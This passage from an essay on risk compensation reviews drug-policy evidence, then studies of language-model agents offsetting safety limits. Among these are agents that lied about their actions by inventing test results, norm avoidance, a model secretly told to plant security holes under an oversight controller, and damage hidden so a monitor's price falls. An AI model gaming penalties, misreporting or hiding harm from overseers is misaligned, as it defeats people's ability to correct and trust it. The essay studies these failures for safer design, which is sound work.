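$P$ is 0 before the first kit and 1 afterwards, so $\beta_2$ measures a sudden jump in the death rate. $k$ is the time since the first kit, so $\beta_3$ measures a change in the trend. The best estimate of the jump was a rise of 9%, but this was not clearly different from zero. The death rate then fell by 16% a year relative to the earlier trend. Together, these estimates put deaths about 8% below that trend after one year and 23% below it after two.

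Death rates rose over the period in both groups. The quarterly rate went from 3.5 to 5.7 per 100,000 people in places that dispensed kits, and from 1.0 to 4.2 in places that didn't. The places without kits were mostly small, with about 4,000 people on average, compared with 28,000 in places with kits. If fentanyl reached small towns later, their death rates would have been catching up anyway, and the kits would look more effective than they were. Xuan and colleagues adjusted for fentanyl's share of opioid deaths in each town and found no difference in trends beforehand, which makes this less likely.

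Some studies found less benefit. Xuan and colleagues mention one from Ontario in which pharmacy naloxone was not followed by fewer deaths, and one from the United States in which the benefit came mainly from states that had passed laws before 2011. The evidence as a whole makes a complete offset unlikely, but it doesn't rule out some extra risk-taking, since total deaths can fall even if some people take more risks.

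### Following the same people

Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023) examined the question more directly in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*. They used data from a long-running Melbourne study of people who inject drugs, who are interviewed about once a year. Some participants went to a training session where they learned to respond to an overdose and received naloxone to take home. The researchers compared how often each of these participants had injected in the past week at interviews before and after the training.

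The comparison is based on 933 interviews with 189 people. The abstract's figure of 1,328 participants covers everyone in the Melbourne study.

In interviews, people reported injecting an average of 10.0 times a week before training and 12.9 times after it. The two averages weight people differently, because some had given many more interviews before training than others. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the rate after training was 1.04 times the rate before. After they adjusted for things such as housing, income and drug treatment, the ratio was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). People also used drugs alone about as often as before, which matters because nobody can give naloxone to someone who is alone.

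So the best estimate is a slight fall, but a rise of up to 20% is possible. The effect of such a rise would depend on how well naloxone works. If having naloxone nearby halves the chance that an injection kills, 20% more injections would leave the risk of death 40% lower instead of 50%, an offset share of 20%. If it cuts the chance by only 10%, the same rise would make the risk of death higher than before.

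The study also has no comparison group of untrained people. It measures the number of injections rather than the dose, so it would not detect a change in someone who injects as often as before but buys stronger heroin.

Earlier research found similar results. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues describe a systematic review by Tse and colleagues (2022), which found five studies of heroin use before and after people received naloxone. None showed an increase, and some showed a small decrease. In one, people injected on 6.8 days in the month before and 6.6 days in the month after. Few of these studies controlled for other changes in people's lives, so they are weaker evidence than the Melbourne study.

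Kerensky and Walley report that patients taking prescribed opioids for chronic pain made fewer opioid-related emergency visits when clinics also prescribed naloxone, and that the naloxone had no net effect on their opioid dose.

### Dread of withdrawal

Being revived with naloxone (brand name Narcan) is miserable, whereas a driver who walks away from a crash barely notices the seat belt. For *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan’d*, Lai, Goldfine and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten opioid users in a Massachusetts emergency department, eight of whom had been revived with naloxone. These eight described nausea, vomiting and pain all over the body, and one called it the worst pain he had ever felt.

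All ten said that having naloxone around didn't make them use more, and some said they now used less so that nobody would have to give it to them. For an experienced user, naloxone replaces a small chance of death with a much larger chance of a terrible hour. Using less makes sense if people respond more to a likely unpleasant experience than to an unlikely disaster, as Leonard Evans argued about speeding fines and road deaths.

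Interviews with ten people in one hospital can't show how common this attitude is, and patients may not want to admit recklessness to medical researchers. Several denied taking bigger doses because of naloxone but thought other users might, and some people do seem to. The psychiatrist Sally Satel told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that patients occasionally describe naloxone as a kind of insurance. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues cite another set of interviews, in which some people in drug treatment said they or their friends had taken more risks, such as injecting heroin laced with fentanyl.

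The person who carries naloxone is also not the person it protects. None of the ten users had ever given themselves naloxone, and all of them thought it would be difficult or impossible. A kit protects the carrier's friends, so any extra risk-taking might show up in them and not in the carrier. The Melbourne study followed only the people who had received the training.

### Why state totals and individual records can disagree

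Doleac and Mukherjee's findings and the Melbourne findings may not disagree. Doleac and Mukherjee's confidence interval for emergency visits runs from about 2% to 29% more, and the Melbourne interval for injections runs from 31% fewer to 20% more. A true increase of 10% in both outcomes would be consistent with both intervals.

Even with perfect data, the two kinds of study could produce different results, because they cover different people. State totals include people who start using opioids because naloxone makes it seem safer. A study of people who already inject leaves out these new users, as do interviews with experienced users.

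State totals also include people who would otherwise have died. Suppose 2 of every 100 users die each year and naloxone saves one of them. After a year there are 99 users instead of 98, so total drug use is about 1% higher even though nobody has changed their habits. That increase is too small to explain a 15% rise in emergency visits within months, although overdose survivors probably have more overdoses than the average user.

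Emergency visits can also rise because people revived with naloxone often go to a hospital, while those who die at home may never reach one. Bystanders may be more willing to call an ambulance, too, if they expect the crew to have naloxone. Doleac and Mukherjee accept this possibility but point out that deaths should then have fallen. However, a survey in Baltimore found that fewer people would call for help once they had learned to use naloxone themselves, which could bias the count of emergency visits downward.

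Finally, a state study compares places, so anything that hits some states harder than others, as fentanyl did, can distort its results. The Melbourne study compares people with their own past, so anything else that changes in their lives around the time they get training can distort its results. For example, people might seek training because a friend has just overdosed, and be more cautious for that reason.

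Studies of individuals are better evidence on whether people inject more after getting naloxone, because they measure injecting among the people who received it. They suggest no large increase. Estimating the number of lives saved requires population studies, most of which suggest fewer deaths.

### Clean syringes

Syringe exchanges give people who inject drugs clean needles so they don't share used ones. In *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, Cerdá, Krawczyk and colleagues (2021) find substantial support for using exchanges to prevent HIV and hepatitis C. Studies also suggest that exchanges help people get treatment and naloxone.

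Clean needles don't prevent overdoses, so if needle exchanges made people inject more, we would expect fewer infections and more overdoses. The economist Analisa Packham found this pattern in a study of recent exchange openings in the United States. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18%, but opioid-related deaths rose.

Her result has the same weakness as the naloxone study. Many exchanges opened while fentanyl was spreading, and a county is more likely to open one when its drug problem is getting worse. Deaths could therefore have risen for those reasons rather than because of the exchange. To show risk compensation, researchers would need to find that people inject more often once they have clean needles.

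### Pills that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that HIV-negative people take to avoid getting HIV. The suspected response is that people who take it stop using condoms. Unlike condoms, PrEP doesn't protect against other sexually transmitted infections, so a change in condom use matters more for those infections than for HIV.

Suppose that PrEP cuts a man's chance of catching HIV by 90% each time he has sex without a condom, and that he starts having sex without a condom twice as often. His risk of HIV falls by 80% instead of 90%, an offset share of 11%. But his exposure to syphilis and gonorrhoea doubles, and PrEP doesn't protect against either.

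Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, review studies of how people behaved while taking PrEP. One meta-analysis found that PrEP prevented HIV and found no evidence of riskier sex, though the participants had also received counselling. Another review, of studies in which everyone knew they were taking PrEP, found some evidence that sex without condoms increased, perhaps only among men who were already having sex without them. In interviews with 41 participants in a British trial, about half said they had taken more risks.

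These results may differ partly because of what participants knew. In a placebo trial, participants don't know whether they have the real pill, so both groups should feel equally protected. Comparing them can't show how people behave when they are sure they are protected. Rojas Castro and colleagues note that a proper test would need one group that believed it was protected and another that didn't, which would be unethical.

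PrEP users have regular check-ups, and doctors who test more people in more parts of the body will find more infections, so more diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections among users don't establish whether PrEP leads them to take more risks. One model suggests that if enough men took PrEP, this testing would reduce these other infections overall, because doctors would treat them earlier.

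Research on treatment for people who already have HIV is just as divided. Doleac and Mukherjee cite a 2006 study by Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman, which found that treatment more than doubled patients' number of sexual partners and contributed to a large increase in new infections. Rojas Castro and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies in which people on treatment were less likely to have sex without a condom. People who take their medication reliably may be more careful in general, so selection could explain some of this difference.

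Rojas Castro and colleagues want researchers to drop the idea of risk compensation here. They argue that it treats fear of HIV as a useful way to control people's sex lives, and that relief from this fear is a benefit in itself. That is a fair point about how to value a change in behaviour, but we still need to know whether behaviour changes, because this affects how much testing and treatment for other infections people will need.

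### The reformulation of OxyContin

The clearest case of offsetting in drug policy followed a change to a pill, rather than a new protection for users. In 2010, the maker of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller that many people misused, made the pill harder to tamper with. Doleac and Mukherjee cite two studies of the change, one by Alpert, Powell and Pacula and the other by Evans, Lieber and Power. Both found that the new pill did not reduce opioid-related deaths, because users switched to heroin.

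This is displacement, since the harm moved from one drug to another, and it could happen without anyone feeling safer. People who were dependent on opioids still wanted them after the pill changed, and heroin was available and cheap. According to a study cited by Cerdá and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram of heroin fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008.

The low price is also a reason for caution, because some people would probably have switched to heroin anyway. But other restrictions on prescription opioids had similar results. Many states set up databases that let doctors see which opioids a patient had already received. A study by Mallatt, which Doleac and Mukherjee cite, found that heroin crime then rose in the places where misuse of oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, had been highest.

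Deaths from prescription opioids had levelled off by 2011, but heroin deaths rose from 1.0 per 100,000 Americans in 2010 to 4.9 in 2018. Counting only prescription opioid deaths would have made the restrictions seem to be working, because it would have missed the harm that shifted to heroin.

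## Tests and observations of language-model agents

Companies train language models on human writing, then usually train them further with rewards. A language-model agent is a model with tools that let it edit files or run commands. It might offset a limit by imitating people who take more risk when they feel protected, or by finding a trick that earns more points, as the agent in the vase world did. Few researchers have tested for either directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims.

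### Answers about a new safety rule

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for 30 human biases, including risk compensation. Each risk-compensation question cast the model as a manager with a risky option and described the personal risk involved. The model gave the probability that it would choose that option, in steps of ten percentage points. In a second version of the question, the organisation had just introduced a rule that reduced the risk.

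If $a_1$ is the answer without the rule and $a_2$ is the answer with it, the score is

$$m = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

A model that goes from 40% to 50% scores 0.2 (10/50). A model that ignores the rule scores 0, and one that becomes more cautious scores below 0. The 20 models averaged 0.07, with scores ranging from −0.10 to GPT-4o's 0.29.

A model that moved from 50% to 54% would score about 0.07. If the rule halved the danger, expected harm would then fall by 46% instead of 50%, so the offset share would be 8%.

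This may not be a bias at all. Peltzman's driver also takes more risk when an accident is likely to do less harm, and that isn't irrational. It would be harder to defend a manager who gave the same answer however dangerous the option was.

The models were also answering hypothetical questions, and they are now two years old. A later working paper, *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Choices about risk involve both preferences and beliefs, so the 2024 average is a poor guide to what a current model would say and an even poorer guide to what it would do.

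### Groups of agents told to refuse harm

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) compares a result in groups of agents to Wilde's risk homeostasis. Ten agents played residents of a facility whose authority figure became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. Fukui varied how many of the agents, from none to all ten, were instructed to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people, and ran each version 15 times in English and 15 in Japanese.

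The outcome measure was an index of "collective pathology" based on keywords and punctuation. After putting three shares on a common scale, the index adds the share of remarks marked as private thoughts to the share containing sexual words, then subtracts the share containing protective words. A higher score is meant to indicate a worse outcome.

| Language | No agents instructed | All agents instructed |
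|---|---|---|
| English | +1.27 | −1.22 |
| Japanese | −0.52 | +1.00 |

The instruction seemed to help in English but do harm in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". The English effect is very large. The Japanese effect is smaller, and a gap of that size would turn up by chance about 4 times in 100. Fukui hadn't predicted the reversal and hadn't preregistered an analysis plan for this first study. When Fukui repeated the comparison with three families of models, the English improvement appeared in all three, but the Japanese backfire depended on the model.

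I don't think the design tests risk compensation, even where the backfire appeared. A seat belt reduces the harm a crash does to the driver, but an instruction to refuse harm doesn't reduce the consequences to an agent of causing it. The nearest equivalent would be for the uninstructed agents to become careless because others were protecting the victims. But the uninstructed agents couldn't tell which agents had the instruction, and their scores show no clear trend. In the Japanese groups, they averaged −0.52 when nobody had the instruction, −0.71 when half the group had it and −0.22 when 80% had it. The instructed agents scored worse than the uninstructed ones in the same groups.

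It isn't clear that the instructed agents behaved worse. They made more protective remarks, which lower the index, so its rise must have come from private thoughts or sexual words. An agent that objects to a sexual act by name may add to the count of sexual words. When the authority figure imposed silence, agents refused 74% of the time in fully instructed Japanese groups and 52% in groups with no instruction.

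Fukui replies that these refusals were mostly vague appeals to group harmony, which don't help any particular victim. That is a reasonable concern, and such appeals made up 89% of protective remarks in Japanese. But they also made up 89% in groups without the instruction, so the instruction led to more protective remarks without making them vaguer.

### Agents that restored damaged files

Reversing accidental damage is a good kind of undoing, like closing the front door on the way to the shop. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, tested whether a coding agent would reverse such damage without being asked. They built a filesystem that keeps snapshots and holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files it created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier snapshot.

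The researchers gave the agent, Claude Code, 11 routine tasks, such as formatting code or cleaning up old files, in which the command also did hidden damage. Nobody told the agent to look for it. In 8 tasks, the agent noticed the damage and restored the earlier state. For example, when a program meant to check code for mistakes deleted two files, the agent remarked that this was unusual for such a tool and undid the change. With its ordinary setup, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other.

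In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. In one, a script copied the source code to a new location and then deleted the original. The agent took the deletion for a normal part of deploying software. In another, an installer overwrote the user's settings with its own defaults, and the agent considered this change safe and expected.

The agent can only get these tasks right by working out which effects belong to the job. None of the usual baselines could make that distinction in the gridworlds, where the vase and the front door had to be treated in opposite ways. A language model can often do so because it has learned what a code formatter is for. It seems to fail when the damage looks like something the job might involve. But the projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was probably easier to spot than in real work.

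The new filesystem gave the agent both a list of changes and an easy way to undo them, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The experiment also had no side-effect penalty. An agent that repairs accidental damage of its own accord might still undo its finished task if a penalty made that worthwhile.

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Among reports of actual harm or a working attack where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of cases. It acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and lied about what had happened in 11%, for instance by inventing test results. These aren't rates for ordinary use, because people rarely report an agent that fixed its own mistake.

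### A penalty for harmful favours

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested how agents respond to a penalty on side effects. Two agents work on separate tasks in the same codebase, and each can edit only its own files. An agent that needs a change to the other's file is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer stops answering after two warm-up tasks. The file's owner can still make the change as a favour, without review.

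In the penalty experiment, the obvious way to do the favour always broke a service belonging to an absent team. A more careful change, such as raising a limit for one service instead of for everyone, would have helped the other agent just as well without breaking anything.

The researchers ran the model GPT-6 Luna on 200 of these tasks without a penalty and 200 with a penalty. Agents normally earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed. Under the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. Two other groups of agents had no penalty but received error reports after each task. The last column is the product of the first two.

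| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or reports | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Reports of failures and the files responsible | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Reports that also identify the exact change | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved the share of tasks in which a favour did harm, mostly because agents did favours more safely. Agents also sometimes avoided the penalty by not helping, and in one case an owner held back a change that it had made safely when there was no penalty. But doing fewer favours, each as risky as before, would only have reduced harm from 34% of tasks to 31%.

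It is less clear that the loss of points caused this, because agents under the penalty also saw a running record of the points they had lost and the number of tests that had failed. Agents that received only error reports did nearly as well, and they helped each other more often. Information about the damage may have mattered more than an incentive to avoid it.

The penalty was also only stated in the agents' instructions. In the gridworld experiments, the learner adapted to the penalty over thousands of training episodes. GPT-6 Luna worked under its penalty for a dozen tasks at a time and had no training on it, so it had much less opportunity to discover a trick for avoiding it.

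Even so, one example from Choudhury and colleagues looks like counterbalancing. A service needed its share of a message queue raised from 2 units to 6. The queue could handle 1,200 messages a second, or 120 per unit. Without the penalty, the owner raised the share and left the capacity alone, so each unit could handle only about 86 and the other services suffered. With the penalty, the owner also raised the stated capacity to 1,680, which brought each unit back to 120.

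The extra capacity is simply a good solution if there are machines to provide it. If the agent only changed a number in a file, the tests pass but the other services still slow down. A penalty based on those tests would be the same in both cases. Choudhury and colleagues note that the example doesn't demonstrate a real increase in capacity.

### Rules that leave another route open

Another of their experiments comes closer to displacement. The researchers told agents to send change requests only to the reviewer, and the agents completely stopped asking the file's owner directly. But favours fell only from 86% of tasks to 61%, because owners could see the requests in a shared channel and acted on them anyway. Favours that nobody had directly asked the owner for rose from about 52% of tasks to 61%. This increase offset a little over a quarter of the loss in favours that had followed a direct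 request.

Some of this may not be a change in behaviour. When an owner had seen both a direct request and a general one, the researchers counted the favour as requested, although the owner might have done it either way. The share of favours that did harm stayed at about 44%. A different rule, which told agents to make only the changes their own task needed, eliminated favours.

An agent can also get around a rule by arranging for an exception to apply. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and studies it in ordinary reinforcement learners, not language models. In one example, a version of Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts except in self-defence, which applies when an orange ghost is next to the player. Eating a ghost earns extra points, so a learner has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. It then eats ghosts without breaking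 the rule. This is a kind of displacement, because the harm moves from cases that count as violations to cases that don't.

A ban on using exceptions would be too strict, since a car may have to drive on the pavement when something blocks the road. Under Alcaraz's definition, an agent may use an exception it didn't cause if it has no other way to reach its goal. It may also use an exception it triggered while pursuing another legitimate goal, if it couldn't have reached that other goal without triggering the exception.

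To apply this, the learner needs a test of whether it caused the exception. It estimates a value $Q_D(s, a, n)$, which is lower when taking action $a$ in state $s$ is more likely to make an exception to norm $n$ apply. The agent is responsible for the exception if it chose $a$ when some other action $x$ was available with

$$Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)$$

The simplest remedy ranks the agent's aims in a strict order, with avoiding violations first, avoiding reliance on exceptions it is responsible for second, and seeking reward last. A large enough reward can outweigh an ordinary side-effect penalty, but under this ranking no reward can justify creating an exception.

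Alcaraz illustrates the problem with a tram that may break the speed limit only when it is late. If the tram is rewarded for carrying more passengers, it does best by waiting too long at a stop and then speeding to catch up. With the strict order, the tram leaves on time.

A policy that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one of six small test cases. The simplest remedy worked in four, and the most elaborate, which also takes the agent's legitimate goals into account, worked in all six. But Alcaraz designed the cases around the same conditions as the definition, and each has only a handful of states and no randomness. The results show that the remedy works as designed, but not how often a learner would look for exceptions in a realistic task.

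Displacement also requires a harm that the limit does not cover. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine language models drive tractors in a farming game. A tractor lost 10 units of fuel if it hit a rock and none if it drove over an animal. Going around an animal usually took 2 units. Every model avoided the rocks almost perfectly.

When the instructions said that the team's score would include morality, the share of animals that each model ran over ranged from 0.4% to 98.8%. Without that statement, each of the six models that reasoned before answering ran over more than 84%. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18%, even though the instructions kept the sentence about morality.

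So the models responded reliably to a stated penalty, but their response to a harm with no penalty depended on the instructions. This makes displacement possible but doesn't demonstrate it. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to remove the penalty for hitting rocks and check whether the models then ran over fewer animals.

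## When to expect offsetting, and how to design limits for it

How much people offset varies widely. Cyclists seem to offset little of a helmet's benefit, while players in Janssen's driving game sped up until their risk per hour returned to its previous level. Hedlund proposed four conditions for predicting when people will compensate, and Vrolix's review (Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, 2006) quotes a rule of thumb for each.

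For offsetting to occur, the measure has to be visible, because people are unlikely to react to something they haven't noticed. It also has to affect them, for instance by making the activity easier or making them feel safer. They need a motive to change their behaviour and the freedom to do so, which drivers mostly have, since the police don't enforce most traffic laws rigorously. Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, likewise treats a motive as necessary but not sufficient, and asks what opportunities drivers have to act on it.

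Gamble and Walker's balloon game would be an exception to the first two conditions, if the result holds up.

### The four conditions in learners

Training makes high-scoring actions more likely, so a limit starts to shape a learner's behaviour as soon as it changes the scores, whether or not the learner notices the limit.

Once training stops, a fixed policy acts the same way behind a new shield as it did without one, unless its input includes information about the shield. A language-model agent can read about a safeguard in its instructions or see that a command failed, so visibility matters again when such an agent is in use.

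The condition that a measure must affect the person can be stated exactly for a learner. The limit must change how one course of action scores relative to another. A penalty of 5 on every possible course would change nothing, but a tiny difference in penalty between courses can be enough if nothing else in the score counters it.

But the learner has to experience the difference. Suppose a penalty applies only when an accident happens, and a risky habit causes one accident in 10,000 runs. A learner that trains for 5,000 runs has about a 61% chance of never seeing the penalty, like a driver who goes years without a crash. A penalty on the calculated risk of each action avoids this problem and gives the learner much more information to exploit.

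Unlike Peltzman's driver, who enjoys speed, a learner has no preference for risk itself and speeds up only if that raises its reward. If the reward depends only on whether a robot delivers a parcel, a better bumper gives the robot no reason to drive faster.

Few rewards are that simple, though. Many designers discount later rewards, and with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward is worth about 10% more if the learner gets it ten steps sooner. That can be enough to make a learner respond to added safety by going faster, even if the designer never included a term for speed in the reward.

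Learners also lack some of the things that keep people from offsetting. A driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it may keep driving as before out of habit, or because a passenger would complain about riskier driving. A learner has only a weak equivalent of habit. Late in training it rarely tries anything new, so it may never discover an offsetting behaviour that would increase its reward.

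Learners also differ from drivers in their freedom to offset a limit. A traffic law covers a whole road but police enforce it patchily, whereas a penalty in a learner's reward applies every time to whatever it measures and never to anything else. We should therefore expect learners to comply with the limit as written and to offset it by undoing, counterbalancing or displacement. An agent in a small gridworld has few ways to do this, while an agent with a command line has many.

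Offsetting is most likely when a learner keeps training after the limit is in place, gets more reward for speed or output, and can easily take actions that the limit doesn't cover. It is least likely when the policy is fixed and has no information about the limit, or when extra risk brings no extra reward. The percentages from seat-belt studies are a poor guide in either case, because they depend on attention and habits that learners don't share.

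### Choosing what the penalty counts

The inaction and stepwise baselines each handle one kind of undoing badly, but a designer can choose between them based on the job. An agent that shuts down overheating machines should have a stepwise baseline, since undoing its work would bring the danger back. An agent that unlocks accounts while it repairs them needs an inaction baseline set at the start of the job, so that it has a reason to lock them again. Many jobs include both kinds of change, though, and either baseline will handle some of those changes badly.

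The designer can handle both by separating the results of a task from the means. The designer lists the results the agent must leave in place, and the agent can lower its side-effect total only by reversing other changes. Lifting the vase then adds 2 to the total, and putting it back adds another 2. Opening the front door adds 5, and closing it subtracts 5.

Someone has to write this list before the work starts, and a listed result can still turn out badly, as with the parcel that blocks a wheelchair ramp. A language model could draft the list, since coding agents can often tell which changes belong to a job. But the agent under the penalty shouldn't write it, because it would gain by leaving off any result it could later reverse for a refund.

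If a limit counts gross change, cancelling one effect with another doesn't lower the total, so the agent has no incentive to do it. But this also penalises genuine repairs. An agent that damages a settings file and then restores it has made two changes instead of one, so it does better to leave the file damaged.

A compromise is to penalise net change and record gross change without penalising it. If an agent's gross change is nine times its net change, it has cancelled most of what it did, and a person can investigate why. This review takes time, and it detects offsetting only after it has happened.

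### Prices, budgets and withheld measures

In the earlier example, an actor with a harm cap of 4 offset the whole benefit of a protection that halved the danger. The designer can prevent this by lowering the cap to 2 when the protection arrives. The actor then stays at its old intensity, and the harm falls from 4 to 2.

The actor gives up some output in return, with a benefit of 16 compared with 17.9 under the old cap. The designer also has to know how well the protection works. If it does nothing, a cap of 2 forces the actor's intensity down from 2 to 1.41 and its benefit down to 13. That mistake loses a lot of output, but it makes the limit too strict rather than too loose.

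A fixed penalty per unit of harm doesn't require this estimate, and it usually preserves part of the benefit. But it doesn't limit total harm, so the agent will cause more harm if its work becomes more valuable.

None of these designs helps with harms that the penalty doesn't measure. For those, designers can keep some outcome measures out of training, as Krakovna and colleagues did with their hidden score in the vase world. An agent can't learn to satisfy a measure that never affects its reward. The drawback is that designers can use such a measure only to detect problems, not to correct them through training.

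A withheld measure also becomes less reliable the more it is used to select agents. If designers train twenty agents and release the one with the best hidden score, they are already optimising for that score. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, found a possible example in a system that revises an agent's instructions and keeps the revision that performs best. Even with a perfect checker, the chosen revision scored 20 percentage points higher on the tasks used to choose it than on tasks held back. The gap could be due to chance, and it didn't appear in a second set of tasks.

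A measure can also fail without anyone noticing. Wang and Qi used a language model on their own platform to score sets of training data, and it was supposed to give lower scores to sets dominated by a few tasks. The deployed version gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data, and gave the same score when they deleted every mention of imbalance from its instructions. Designers can check for this kind of failure in a few runs by deleting what the measure is meant to detect and seeing whether the score changes.

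### A penalty that adjusts itself

Designers rarely know beforehand how strong a penalty should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust its strength while the agent works. At each step the agent considers several actions, one of which is a cautious fallback $a_0$, such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be smaller and weaker models, gives every action a score. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ adds up how far each overseer's score $q_i$ differs from its score for the fallback:

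$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

This is the attainable utility penalty with overseers' scores in place of goals. The agent takes the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is how useful it rates the action. Afterwards the system records a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates the price:

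$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the loss rate the designer will accept and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 0.3, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a safe step lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe steps cancel one violation.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After $T$ steps, the total change in $\lambda$ is $\eta$ times the total loss minus $\eta\alpha T$. Rearranging gives

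$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}$$

Now suppose that above some price $\bar\lambda$ the agent always chooses the fallback, and that the fallback never causes a loss. Then $\lambda$ can overshoot $\bar\lambda$ by at most one step before it starts to fall, so it never exceeds $\bar\lambda + \eta$. The average loss is therefore at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

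The second term shrinks as the run gets longer. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1.5, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the other values are as above, the average over 300 steps can't exceed 7%. This holds even if an adversary picks the situations the agent meets. If the system learns of each loss up to $D$ steps late, the bound rises by only $D/T$.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and half the time they secretly told it to plant a security hole in the most thorough one. Ten smaller models scored each patch, and the least thorough patch served as the fallback. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of problems we would expect an agent to solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the most and least thorough patches, in proportions that deploy the same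 share of planted holes.

| Target rate | Deployed patches with a hole | Problems solved | Solved by random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No limit | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted holes stays close to the target, as the theory predicts. The controller can achieve this even with poor overseers, by making the agent more cautious until the losses stop. Good overseers should also raise the number of problems solved, but these gained at most about one percentage point over random mixing, or three or four problems out of 300.

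The method did better in a text adventure game, where the loss counted avoidable ethical violations. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as much reward as without a limit.

The calibrated penalty is a budget, as in the earlier models, so the agent will completely offset a new safeguard as long as the target still restrains it. If a developer adds a scanner that removes half of the planted holes before deployment, $\lambda$ drifts down until the loss rate is back at the target. To keep the benefit, the developer has to lower $\alpha$ when adding the scanner, or set a minimum for $\lambda$.

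Keeping $\lambda$ at a minimum of zero or higher also prevents the penalty from becoming a bonus. In the general form of the algorithm, $\lambda$ can fall below zero if losses stay under the target for long enough, and the agent then gains by choosing actions the overseers flag. It would behave like Wilde's driver, who looks for more risk when life is too safe. In the software experiment, Overman and Bayati stopped $\lambda$ at zero.

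The guarantee also covers only recorded losses. If an agent hides damage or moves it somewhere nobody looks, the price falls as if the agent had been careful. Because the guarantee applies to a long-run average, the researchers consider the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

### Actions an agent can take back

A developer can limit what an agent does without permission according to how reversible each action is, instead of penalising change. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes in *Can You Undo It?*. R0 is for actions that only read. R1 is for actions after which the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and R2 is for those where the restored state differs slightly in a way the user has accepted. R3 is the default for destructive actions inside a closed system. R4 covers sending content to outsiders and anything the classifier doesn't recognise.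 In the standard setup, the agent must ask before any action in R2 or above.

An action qualifies for exact restoration only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Posting a public message fails the last condition, because people may have read it before the agent deletes it.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their system would have asked. In 29 runs, an attack had reached its goal and they could trace it to a particular action. Their system would have asked before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether the action writes anything would have asked in 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. Their system would have caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treats a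 visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result depends heavily on that choice.

The classes are still unsettled. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with suggestions from an AI, he chose the same class as the draft list for 75 of them and a higher class for 67.

The recovery experiments show that undoing an action can cause harm even when the undo works perfectly. An agent creates a database table, somebody else adds a row to it, and the agent then deletes the table. The database looks as it did before the agent started, so a penalty on net change would be zero, but the other person's work is gone. Restoring a whole file from a saved copy likewise erases any edits a colleague has made since. A safer rollback first checks for later changes and stops if they overlap with the changes it would undo.

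Wang and Qi measured how well rollback works when the change is to the agent itself. Restoring a saved copy of the old instructions brought the agent's results back within the usual variation between runs. When there was no saved copy and the system had to write an undo, the share of tasks with the same outcome as before fell by a further 16 percentage points. While the new instructions were in use, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and rollback can't change outcomes that users have already received.

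### Developers who rely on the protection

Hedlund's conditions apply more directly to agent developers than to the agents. Developers know which safeguards they have installed, have commercial reasons to use the added safety, and can usually change the agent's settings.

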